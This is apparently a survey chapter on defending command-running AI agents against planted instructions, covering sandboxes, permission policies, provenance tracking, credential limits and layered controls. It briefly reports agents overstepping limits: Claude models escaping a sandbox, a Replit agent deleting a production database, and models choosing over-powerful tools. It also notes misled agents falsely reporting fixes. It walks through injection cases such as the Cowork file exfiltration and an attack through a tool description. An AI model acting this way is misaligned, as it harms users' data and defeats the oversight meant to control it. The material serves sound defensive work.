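Claude Code and Codex mostly set their limits before a command starts. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a Linux sandbox that can also set limits while the command is running. They designed it to work without administrator rights and to start fast enough for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute.

Sandlock separates rules that can be settled before a command runs, such as which folders it may read, from rules that depend on what happens during the run. It passes the first kind to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them without Sandlock's involvement. Sandlock will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, where some of the protection would be missing.

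Whether to allow some system calls depends on what the command is trying to do, such as which address it is trying to contact. For these calls, the kernel pauses the command and notifies a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf.

If a supervisor read the destination from the command's memory, approved it and let the call continue, another part of the same program could change the destination before the kernel read it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the destination once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Before inspecting the arguments of a program that is about to start, it freezes every process that could change them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

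Wang and Zheng use these arguments to detect when a task enters a new phase. Installing packages needs the network, for instance, but the tests that follow may not. A developer can write a short function that cuts off the network when the test program starts, without restarting the task. Wang and Zheng do not use the arguments as a boundary, since hostile code can rename a forbidden program or do the same work another way.

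Sandlock can also make a command's file changes reversible by storing them in a separate layer, where the command can read them as if they were real. When the command finishes, the host program can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. An administrator could let a proposed repair run against the web server's settings, look at the altered files and then decide whether to apply the changes. This helps with mistakes as well as attacks, but it can't undo sending data over the network.

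A developer can also divide a task into stages with different limits and connect them with pipes, which carry the output of one program to the next. For example, one stage could read private files without network access, while another could use the network but not open those files. An instruction planted in a stage's input cannot give that stage access it lacks, but it can still influence what the stage passes on. The developer also has to divide the task sensibly, because the separation does little to protect the private files if the first stage sends everything it has read to the second.

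Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a machine with a laptop-class processor and 8 GB of memory. They tested sustained work with Redis, a fast database, and tested the supervisor's handling of network traffic with a separate exchange of small messages.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
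| Network round trip, checked by the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs, with no supervisor |

Starting a new container for each command in a 50-command task would add about 13 seconds in total with Docker and 0.3 seconds with Sandlock. Many developers avoid most of this delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but all the commands then share the same limits. The extra 35 microseconds per network exchange is negligible compared with a language model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second. The Redis test used only fixed rules, so it does not measure the overhead of capturing file changes.

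There is less evidence on protection. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden folder and contacting an address that was not on the list, and all ten gave the right result. These checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they do not test the rules against a determined attacker. Python, Node and two other common development tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but no wider study of compatibility has been done.

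Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock's caps on memory and process count depend on the supervisor counting requests, so the caps stop accidents better than deliberate attempts to exhaust the machine. Kernel faults are outside Sandlock's scope, and Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead for mutually hostile customers sharing a machine. They consider MCP servers a natural use. A command service could keep running normally and start each tool call in its own sandbox, with rules for that tool. This would fill the gap Claude Code's sandbox leaves around local MCP servers.

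### Harm inside the boundary

A sandbox has to leave the agent enough access to do its job, and a misled agent can misuse that access. If the maintenance agent may edit the web server's settings, planted text can lead it to break them. Cowork lets users share a folder with read-only access, with read and write access, or with read and write access but no deletion. The last option would stop an agent from deleting a report, but the agent could presumably still overwrite it with nonsense. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit to version control often so that they can undo changes.

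Some of this damage happens later. OpenAI warns that a confined command may write a script or build step that another person or program then runs outside the sandbox. The harmful code runs with the rights of whoever starts it, even though the kernel enforced every limit while the agent was working.

An agent can also leak data through an approved destination. In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the connection because Cowork needs to contact `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's own token. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. An administrator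 who approves a file-sharing or code-hosting site for downloads may therefore also be allowing an agent to upload files there.

A related problem, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes, is that code written by an agent can use the credentials available in its environment. If those include the key to a company's cloud storage, and the storage service is an approved destination, a command can delete the company's files there without touching a protected file on the local machine. The local kernel checks only whether the connection is permitted, so the limit has to be on the credential itself.

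The sandbox itself can also have faults. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. In its own products, however, it has found widely used components, such as gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs virtual machines, to be dependable. The part that failed in the Cowork case was the proxy that Anthropic had written itself.

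## Late 2025 to 2026: permission policies and limited credentials

A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the agent is working on. If it lets the maintenance agent change the web server's settings, the agent can do so even when the administrator has only asked about disk space. In the GrantBox tests, agents could reach many times more tools than an ordinary task needed. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can call from the effects its user has authorized. A permission policy expresses what the user has authorized as machine-readable rules, which a program outside the model enforces.

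### AgentBound's permission lists

Android apps have to declare which parts of a phone they want to use. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agent Execution*, applied this idea to MCP servers in a system called AgentBound, published in October 2025. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes its purpose and lists the kinds of access it needs. A manifest for the maintenance agent's command service might look like this:

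```json
{
  "description": "Reads web server logs and reports disk usage.",
  "permissions": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.system.exec"
  ]
}
```

The second permission lets the server run operating-system commands. Others cover network access, environment variables, the clipboard and devices such as the camera. AgentBound uses the manifest as follows:

1. The server's developer writes the manifest, or corrects a draft that a language model has made from the source code.
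2. Before the server starts, the user makes each general permission specific, for example by naming the one folder it may read.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and environment variables. A firewall blocks all network addresses except the approved ones.
4. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run.

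The server's code stays the same, and the container is ordinary. The manifest adds a statement of what the server needs, which people can review before they install anything.

Bühler and colleagues drafted manifests for 296 popular servers by having a small model read each server's source code five times and a larger model merge the results. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables (where programs often keep access keys), and 74.1% read files.

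They measured accuracy in two ways. First, they sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. The headline accuracy of 80.9% corresponds to just 17 acceptances and four rejections. Second, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the drafts. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 permissions (96.5%), but they matched completely for only 28 of the 48 servers. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the draft had left out a permission, which is fairly safe because the server fails and somebody notices.

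Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers inside AgentBound. It stopped all nine attacks that targeted the machine or the network, including one in which a supposed map server secretly contacted a different address. It did not stop an attack that used instructions in a tool description to make the model divert cryptocurrency payments made through another server, because the diverted payment still went through a permitted service. The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

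AgentBound suits a server with a narrow purpose. A general command service needs `mcp.ac.system.exec` for almost everything it does, and that permission is as broad as a single login scope for `run_command`. The container still limits which files a deletion can reach, but the manifest describes the server and contains nothing about the current task.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent, a system from two campuses of the University of California, sets rules for a single task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, build each rule from an effect (allow or forbid), a tool's name, a condition on the tool's arguments, and a fallback, which is what happens to a blocked call. Suppose the command service offers tools for reading logs and restarting services as well as `run_command`. In slightly simplified notation, a policy for finding out why the web server is slow might be:

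```
allow  read_log         when { file == "access.log" and lines <= 500 }
allow  run_command      when { command in ["df -h", "uptime"] }
forbid restart_service  when { name == "webserver" },
       fallback request user inspection
```

The agent can read up to 500 lines of the access log and run two harmless commands, one of which reports how busy the machine is. If it tries to restart the web server, the administrator decides whether to allow it. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. When the stranger's line in the log leads the model to try to delete the backup folder, Progent blocks the call, however the model words the command. By default, it sends the agent an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can continue its diagnosis.

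Progent's rules can also contain text patterns. A pattern for `run_command` would have the same weakness as a command list, because Progent would compare the text before a shell interpreted it. The rules are more reliable for arguments with a plain meaning, such as a file name or a number of lines.

Few administrators would write a new policy for every request, so Progent has a language model draft the first one from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as results arrive, and text planted in those results could influence it. Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The solver determines whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows and *P*′ is the proposed policy. If so, the change adds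 no permissions and takes effect immediately. Any other change, such as a new rule allowing deletions that planted text led the model to propose, needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion of the policy was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and 6% of updates were expansions. No attacks on that benchmark succeeded when a careful person reviewed the policies.

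Progent looks weaker in tests by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *PACE* compares it with their own system. On MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions, between 8.8% and 46.4% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. On another benchmark, PASB, the worst kind of attack succeeded 62.5% to 80% of the time. The MCPTox result may be partly because the model that writes Progent's first policy reads the tool descriptions and treats them as trustworthy.

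### Policies that track where data came from

A rule that allows the agent to restart the web server applies whether the suggestion came from the administrator or from the log, and Hardy's compiler had a similar problem. A policy can treat the two cases differently if the system records where each argument came from.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is the usual starting point for such systems. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

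1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that carries out the whole task.
2. The program calls the tools and keeps their results in variables. The planning model never sees these results.
3. When the program needs someone to interpret a text, such as a log, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. A special interpreter runs the program, records the sources of every value, and checks a policy against that record before each tool call.

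The stranger's line can distort the second model's summary of the log, but it can't add a deletion to a program that the planning model has already written. The policy can also refuse a call based on where its arguments came from. For example, it can block a restart if the service's name came from the log, or block an email that draws on private files if the recipient isn't allowed to read them. A fixed permission can allow or refuse such an email based only on its recipient and text. Fixed permissions may also block harmless actions. *Data Flow Control* (2026) criticises several earlier defences for this, because they restrict tools without tracking whether sensitive data reaches them.

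CaMeL's protection has gaps. If the program restarts the server when the log contains a certain error, a stranger can trigger a restart by writing that error into the log. *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies for each tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL checks one call at a time and has no language for rules about a whole run, such as a limit on how often the agent may restart the server.

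CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks that agents complete, since the planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off all the policies on data, so the loss came only from separating the two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an alternative design that, with policies switched on, completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks as CaMeL. This design lets the model that reads untrusted text keep some tools, but restricts them according to what the model has read. CaMeL is poorly suited to diagnosing the slow server, as GrantBox's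 plan-first agents were.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In one test, a coordinating agent included text from a database in its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated the text as coming from its user and followed a planted instruction, although both agents were using CaMeL. Sending untrusted values separately from instructions fixes this, but it lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

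PACE, published in October 2026, checks each call just before it runs, without needing a complete program beforehand. It first freezes the call's arguments and compares them with a record of earlier values to find their sources. It then works out the call's effects from a description of the tool, including which resource the call will change and whether the change will last. One check looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could cause a harmful effect. Another compares the effects with what the user's request authorized, including limits on resources, arguments, spending and time. Only the authenticated request can grant authority, so the model's output cannot extend it.

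Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks. On AgentDojo, they report these results for the most successful kind of attack, alongside the share of tasks completed:

| Model and measure | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B, attacks that succeeded | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B, tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks that succeeded | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
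| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, attacks that succeeded | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

The attack rates for CaMeL are hard to reconcile with other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues never measured more than 0.5% on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in its tests. The models and attacks differed, but the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about the ranking. All three works report that CaMeL fails to complete many tasks.

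PACE never lowered task completion by more than three points on the full benchmarks, but in a separate test of its components, on a smaller selection of tasks, completion on one benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. In the same test, an agent with only the check on data paths completed 13.6% of the selected AgentDojo tasks, compared with 76.8% without any defence, presumably because so many of an agent's actions depend on something it has read. The version that Li and colleagues tested therefore lets the check on authority overrule the check on paths. Their mathematical guarantees apply in full only to a stricter version that they did not test.

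An automated attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. PACE recognises copied text and certain encodings of it, but it can miss a value that the model has paraphrased.

### Accounts, roles and keys

A permission policy covers only the calls that pass through the program enforcing it, but limits on a credential apply to every use of it, because the database or cloud service that accepts the credential enforces them. Credential limits are therefore the natural way to prevent the cloud-storage deletions that a local sandbox can't.

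The simplest measure is to give the agent its own account instead of the administrator's. The company can then give that account fewer rights, close it without locking anyone out, and see in its records which changes the agent made. A read-only account limits the agent further. Bühler and colleagues mention an incident at Replit in which a coding agent deleted a live production database while changes were supposed to be frozen. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, regardless of why the agent attempted it. For the slow web server, a read-only account is enough for most of the diagnosis, and the agent needs more rights only when it is ready to make a repair.

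Tokens can expire when the task ends, which limits how long an attacker can exploit them through planted text. They can also be valid for only one action. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer in which agents operate, that combines several such limits. An agent needs permission for the specific resource, and the action must also fall within a ceiling set for the current task. The agent therefore can't use a broad permission left over from earlier work to exceed a narrow ceiling. It can give a helper only permissions it already has. Sending highly sensitive data can require a person's one-time approval of the exact content and recipient. The runtime caused no unauthorized effects and no wrong refusals in an evaluation of 33 tasks, but this was a small test run by the system's designer.

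Keeping secrets out of the agent's process protects them from commands that read files or environment variables and send the contents elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this. MiniScope forwards the agent's requests without giving it a reusable key. This stops an attacker from obtaining the key, but not from influencing what the agent asks MiniScope to do with it. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the key and carries out only the matching operation. This limits an attacker's influence much more, but the user has to approve every operation.

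A credential can permit more than the policy it is meant to enforce. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail in general, which the mail service would accept for any message to anyone. To prevent this, the token has to include the policy's conditions, or another program has to check them before the request reaches the mail service.

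Some limits also need a shared record. If a user authorizes one purchase and the agent gives two helpers a token for one purchase each, both helpers can stay within their limits and the user still ends up with two items. An agent can also buy twice if it loses the connection and retries without knowing that the first attempt succeeded. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving the allowance before each attempt, in a single step that two helpers can't both complete. Cancelling a token blocks later requests but does not withdraw requests that a service has already accepted.

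### Narrow tools and the general shell

Argument rules and credential limits are both easier to write when each tool does one thing. A tool called `restart_service` that takes only a service name has a fairly predictable effect, and its developer can give it a key that only permits restarting services. For `run_command`, the developer has to write rules that infer a command's effect from its text.

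Narrow tools help less if the agent can still use the general shell. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between tools with more and less power. Most sometimes chose the more powerful tool when the other was sufficient, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. *FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency without any attacker. When a request involved several items, models chose a tool that covered everything instead of calling a single-item tool repeatedly. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the ten models in FORTIS included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and vague requests made the problem worse. Training can reduce this tendency, but a service that removes the shell or limits it by policy does not depend on the model's choice.

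The available tools can also change during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current step of its plan. While the maintenance agent reads the log, it would have no tool for restarting or deleting anything, so it could not immediately act on the stranger's line. The stranger's text could still do harm by influencing the details of the planned repair.

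A general shell is useful because one tool gives an agent access to every program on the machine, and the agent can combine those programs in ways nobody planned. Replacing the shell entirely seems less practical than keeping it for looking around under a read-only account and writing narrow tools for changes, which are fewer and more dangerous. Even narrow tools need maintenance. Zhou and Zhang warn that a tool can start sending data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, and a policy written for the old version would still allow it.

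### Who writes the rules, and how they fail

All these systems need someone to decide what a task requires. Security specialists can decide this for a known set of tools. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses policies written separately for each area of AgentDojo. These policies state which purposes each tool may serve and which pairs of permissions an agent must never hold at once. This produces careful rules but takes skilled work for every new set of tools.

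Ordinary users can write simpler rules. In Yan's study, people without a software background mostly chose "ask". Their rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once set-up was included. Such rules also need a program to identify which tools spend money or delete things. The model Yan used for this agreed with human reviewers on the main action of 90 out of 100 unfamiliar tools, but identified the full set of actions for only 69.

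Models can write the policies, but evidence on their accuracy is mixed. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that turned written policies into formal rules in a single attempt. The model got 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something wrong, often because it denied access by default but omitted the rule prohibiting the specific action. It also dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on one. A typical error let every nurse see a record that only the assigned nurse should see. Rules with these errors can still pass a syntax check. AgentBound's drafts mostly erred in the safer direction, perhaps because listing the files and network connections a program uses is easier than interpreting a sentence about who may do what.

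Progent's solver misses this kind of error because it compares a new policy with the previous one. If the first draft was too broad, every later version can be narrower and still permit harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes hand-written Progent policies because their guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It also warns that planted text could lead an update to loosen the limits. The approval step prevents this only if the approver sometimes refuses. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that many people won't.

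Policies also tend to grow, because people add permissions when a refusal blocks real work and rarely remove them later. Rules that expire with the task help, as does a ceiling that later permissions can't exceed. Zhou and Zhang propose limiting permissions earlier, when the agent chooses its plan. If *G* is the set of permissions already granted and *A*(*π*) is the set that plan *π* needs, the agent should first look for an adequate plan with *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none. For example, an agent that can summarise the access log on the server doesn't need permission to upload it to an analysis service, even if uploading it would be more convenient.

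The hardest harmful actions to prevent are those that the policy correctly allows. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards one of several acceptable products. A misled maintenance agent could also restart the web server during its busiest hour, using a tool, an argument and an account that the administrator approved for restarts. Tracking the data helps if the suggestion to restart came from the log, and a limit on restarts would keep repeated restarts from causing a long outage. If the agent misjudges when to restart, the restart will pass both checks and will be blocked only if the administrator thought to add a rule about the time of day.

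## 2026: official guidance and a command service that combines the controls

Logins, command lists, approval prompts, sandboxes and permission policies all have known gaps, and the usual advice is to use several together. In 2026 an industry coalition and six government agencies published such advice for agents. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, documented a command service that applies several controls in sequence.

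### Three sets of advice

The Coalition for Secure AI published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026. Its contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google, IBM and Red Hat. The paper sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and classes more than half of them as conventional security problems, such as stolen tokens and command injection.

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents in general. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out letting an agent repair a company's web server. The NSA, one of the six agencies, published its own document on MCP later that month.

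| | Coalition for Secure AI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | One clear purpose for each tool | Separate agents for separate functions, with a fresh check of authority at each request | Separate trust zones for agents, models, tools and users |
| Input checks | Allowlists at every boundary, including for text a model wrote | Filters for prompt injection and a check of intent before execution | Checks of format, range and the setting in which the tool will use a value |
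| Isolation | A sandbox for every server that runs commands, and more than a container | Enclaves in which agents cannot write to logs | Operating-system limits on each tool, such as seccomp or SELinux |
| Approval | A prompt that ordinary users cannot switch off, or one that the server sends | Designers or operators decide what needs approval, never the agent | Names weak approval as a problem but has no separate recommendation |
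| Logs | Tool, arguments and prompt, at host, client and server | Several independent monitors that check each other | Exact arguments, identities and, where feasible, fingerprints of results |

All three recommend giving agents few privileges, using several layers of controls, and including checks that do not depend on the agent's own model. The Coalition lists "overreliance on the LLM" as a separate threat, in which developers build overly powerful tools because they expect the model to use them properly. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate inquiries would provide, because the NSA helped write the joint guidance and cites the Coalition's work in its own document.

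The agencies recommend denylists as one kind of hard constraint, and the NSA suggests scanning tool output for forbidden keywords. The Coalition asks for allowlists instead, which looks like better advice given Chen and Lin's findings on how much denylists miss.

The joint guidance is the most specific about approval. The agencies want a person to review actions where an error could have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Removing its write access to the logs would prevent it from changing them, even if nobody recognised the request as malicious.

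The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time. This would stop someone from capturing a restart command and resending it later. It would not stop a command prompted by the stranger's line in the access log, because the administrator's own client would sign that command.

The NSA points out that MCP leaves audit logs, token lifetimes and the link between a session and a person largely to implementers. The Coalition describes its paper as guidance, not implementation, and promises reference designs in later papers. None of the three bodies lists which commands to allow or estimates how many approvals a person can review properly.

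None of these documents reports testing its advice. The Coalition and the NSA cite real incidents and demonstrations, which are evidence that the threats are real but not that the remedies work. The six agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Least privilege and isolation have at least been used in ordinary software for decades, unlike newer suggestions such as having agents validate each other's output.

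### Red Hat's linux-mcp-server

The command service `linux-mcp-server` normally runs on the same machine as the agent and connects over SSH to the machines it manages. Red Hat offers it for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) as a developer preview. Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* warns customers not to use it in production. *Manage RHEL with MCP servers and Red Hat Lightspeed* (Spinks, 2026) describes a hands-on lab that used the service at the company's 2026 conference.

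By default, the service, also called the Linux Model Context Protocol server, offers only fixed tools that read information. According to its security guidance, the log-reading tool opens only files that the administrator has listed, and none if the list is empty. The service can also accept HTTP connections, but it does not authenticate them, so the developers advise against using HTTP in production or on untrusted networks.

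Fixed tools soon reach their limits. In an example from Red Hat, users could not create files in a folder although its disk had 9.7 GB free. The fixed disk tool confirmed the free space but could not report on inodes, the records that a file system keeps for each file. So the model ran `df -i` through an optional mode for running scripts and found all 12.6 million inodes in use. It then wrote a short script that traced most of them to one folder. At the administrator's request, it raised the share of the disk available for inodes from 30% to 35%.

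RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution*, the development team's documentation, calls this mode experimental. A script passes through it as follows:

1. The model submits a Bash or Python script with a plain-language description and a statement of whether the script only reads.
2. A second model, called the gatekeeper, checks the script. The user chooses this model.
3. If the script passes, the service issues a token that the agent needs to run it.
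4. A script that only reads can run immediately. If it changes the system, a person has to approve it first.
5. The service runs the script on the target machine, in a sandbox where possible.

RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* lists seven verdicts that the gatekeeper can return. One is OK, and the others flag a wrong description, a breach of policy, an undeclared change to the system, or code that is unclear, dangerous or malicious. When the agent asks to run a script that needs confirmation, it must submit the same script and description that the gatekeeper checked.

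The required description makes approval easier because the administrator can read a sentence before deciding whether to study the code. Checking the description against the script also catches a script that does more than described. But the agent's model writes both the script and the description. If planted text leads the model to conclude that old backups are slowing the server, it may submit a deletion script accurately described as "Delete old backups to free disk space", and the check will find no mismatch. Claude Code's reviewer can compare a script with the administrator's request, but the checks documented here don't.

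The gatekeeper's fixed policy allows software only from sources already set up on the machine and bans all other downloads from the internet. It doesn't cover deleting files or sending data out. A script that sends a private file elsewhere changes nothing on the system, so a person may never be asked to approve it unless the gatekeeper flags it for another reason. The six agencies would require approval for such traffic. Administrators can set the service to require approval for every script, but RHEL Lightspeed advises against this because it could cause approval fatigue, which is a reasonable concern given how Anthropic's testers performed.

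If the agent's program can't display the service's approval window, approval depends on that program's ordinary confirmation prompt. A user can set this prompt to "always allow", which the developers call dangerous. Locking such settings, as the Coalition advises, would help.

RHEL Lightspeed also acknowledges that the sandbox is "currently rudimentary" and that security depends on choosing a suitable gatekeeper. Its documentation lists three models the team has tested, but shows question marks instead of scores. The source code includes a test suite, so administrators can test a gatekeeper themselves.

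Red Hat's published demonstrations involve harmless repairs. In one training exercise, a web server will not start because its settings contain "LListen" instead of "Listen". The agent asks for approval to correct the typo, then for approval of a second script that corrects it and restarts the server. More requests may follow, according to the instructions. Needing several approvals to fix a one-letter typo suggests that a reviewer could tire quickly during a real diagnosis.

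In this design, the narrow tools only read, and every change goes through a general script. This is almost the reverse of keeping a general shell for looking around and writing narrow tools for changes. A general script is useful in cases like the inode example, because few developers would have written a tool for that setting in advance. Red Hat also limits the possible damage by recommending the service only for individual machines and a separate automation product for changes across many.

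### The stranger's command meets each control

Suppose the administrator runs this service in guarded mode and adds several controls. The agent connects to the web server under its own account, which can read logs and edit the server's settings but cannot write to the backup folder. A permission policy covers the current task, and a second machine holds copies of the backups. The agent has just read the planted line with advice to fix slow responses by deleting the backup folder.

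The agent's model is the first control. It receives both the administrator's question and the planted line, and it can ignore the line. If it follows the line, it writes the deletion script and an accurate description of the script.

Before the script can run on the web server, SSH encrypts the connection and checks the agent's key, which passes because it is genuine. A thief who copied the key could do more damage by logging in to the web server directly and skipping every check in `linux-mcp-server`.

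The permission policy receives the tool's name and arguments, including the model's label for whether the script changes the system. A policy for diagnosis could refuse all scripts labeled as making changes until the administrator asks for a repair. If the policy allows too much, or the model falsely labels a script as read-only, the request continues to the gatekeeper.

The gatekeeper receives the script and its description, and may refuse the script if it judges the deletion dangerous. If it approves the script as a correctly described change to the system, the administrator still decides whether to allow it. If it accepts a false description of the script as read-only, the administrator is not asked.

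The administrator can read the description and the script. They know better than anyone else in the chain what they wanted, so they should find it odd if a script deletes backups when they asked about slow pages. But if they click "allow" out of habit, the service starts the script.

The web server's kernel then rejects the script's request to delete files because the agent's account has no write access to the folder. It does this regardless of how the script was described or who approved it. This control fails if the account is root, or if someone earlier gave it write access so that the agent could clean up old backups. The files are then deleted, and the administrator has to rely on the logs and the second copy.

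| Control | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Most planted instructions | Attacks that succeed anyway, and honest mistakes |
| Encryption and login | Commands from people without credentials | Anything the administrator's own agent sends |
| Permission policy | Actions outside the task | Misuse of actions that the task needs |
| Gatekeeper model | Scripts that hide their purpose or break a fixed rule | Openly described changes that nobody wanted |
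| Human approval | Changes that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Hasty approvals, and scripts that never reach the reviewer |
| Restricted account and sandbox | Access to files and networks outside the limits | Damage inside them, such as a broken setting |
| Logs | Damage that would go unnoticed, and repeat attacks | The first attack |
| Separate copies and undo | Permanent loss of files and settings | Downtime and leaked data |

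### Logs and recovery

Red Hat advises developers of MCP servers to keep logs that let an investigator trace an incident from the user's session and prompt to the tool call and its result. No single program in the example has all of this information. The agent's host application holds the conversation, including the planted line. The command service has the exact script, and the web server's kernel can record which files the script touched. An investigator with only the service's log might learn only that the administrator's agent requested a deletion. The host's log would show that the agent had read the access log just beforehand.

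An agent's account of what it did is poor evidence, because a misled model may wrongly report that it fixed the problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *From supervised shells to purpose-built MCP tools* therefore calls for logs that do not depend on the model, even for a server with only a few narrow tools. Red Hat CoP's *Design considerations* recommends `auditd`, a Linux system service that can record which commands an agent runs and which data it accesses.

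In Red Hat's instructions for running `linux-mcp-server` in a container, the service writes its log to the user's home folder on the agent's machine. An agent that also has a shell tool on that machine could probably alter the log, so a copy should go to a machine that the agent can't write to. The NSA wants logs to include exact arguments, but these can contain passwords, and Red Hat recommends removing sensitive information. An administrator could restrict access to the exact log and give most staff an edited copy.

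Logs can also help limit an ongoing attack if a person or program monitors them. Red Hat suggests alerts for sudden increases in requests or repeated failures. It also suggests limiting how long a tool may run and how often a client may call it.

An administrator who saved the old web server settings can restore them in a minute. Restoring a deleted backup folder is harder because it requires a second copy, which helps only if the agent's account has no credentials for the machine that holds it. No copy can undo an hour of downtime or take back a leaked customer list, though replacing leaked keys prevents further use of the old ones.

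The six agencies recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This seems a better basis for approval than whether a script changes the system, because a script can read a private file and send it to an outside address without changing anything, and nobody can take the file back. Correcting the typo "LListen" does change the system, but anyone can reverse it.

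### When layers add up

Several layers of control are safer than one because an attack succeeds only if all of them fail. Suppose a model follows 1% of planted instructions, a gatekeeper misses 10% of the resulting scripts, and a person approves 86% of those that remain, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers let through. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three controls fail is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.86, or about 1 in 1,160, compared with 1 in 1,000 without the human reviewer.

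The figures are only illustrative, and the multiplication is valid only if one failure makes the next no more likely. The general formula for two controls, where *A* and *B* are their failures, is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

Suppose the gatekeeper misses 10% of harmful scripts overall, but half of them when planted text has persuaded the agent to send them. The chance that all three fail then rises to about 1 in 230. If every attack that defeats one control also defeats the other, the second control adds no protection.

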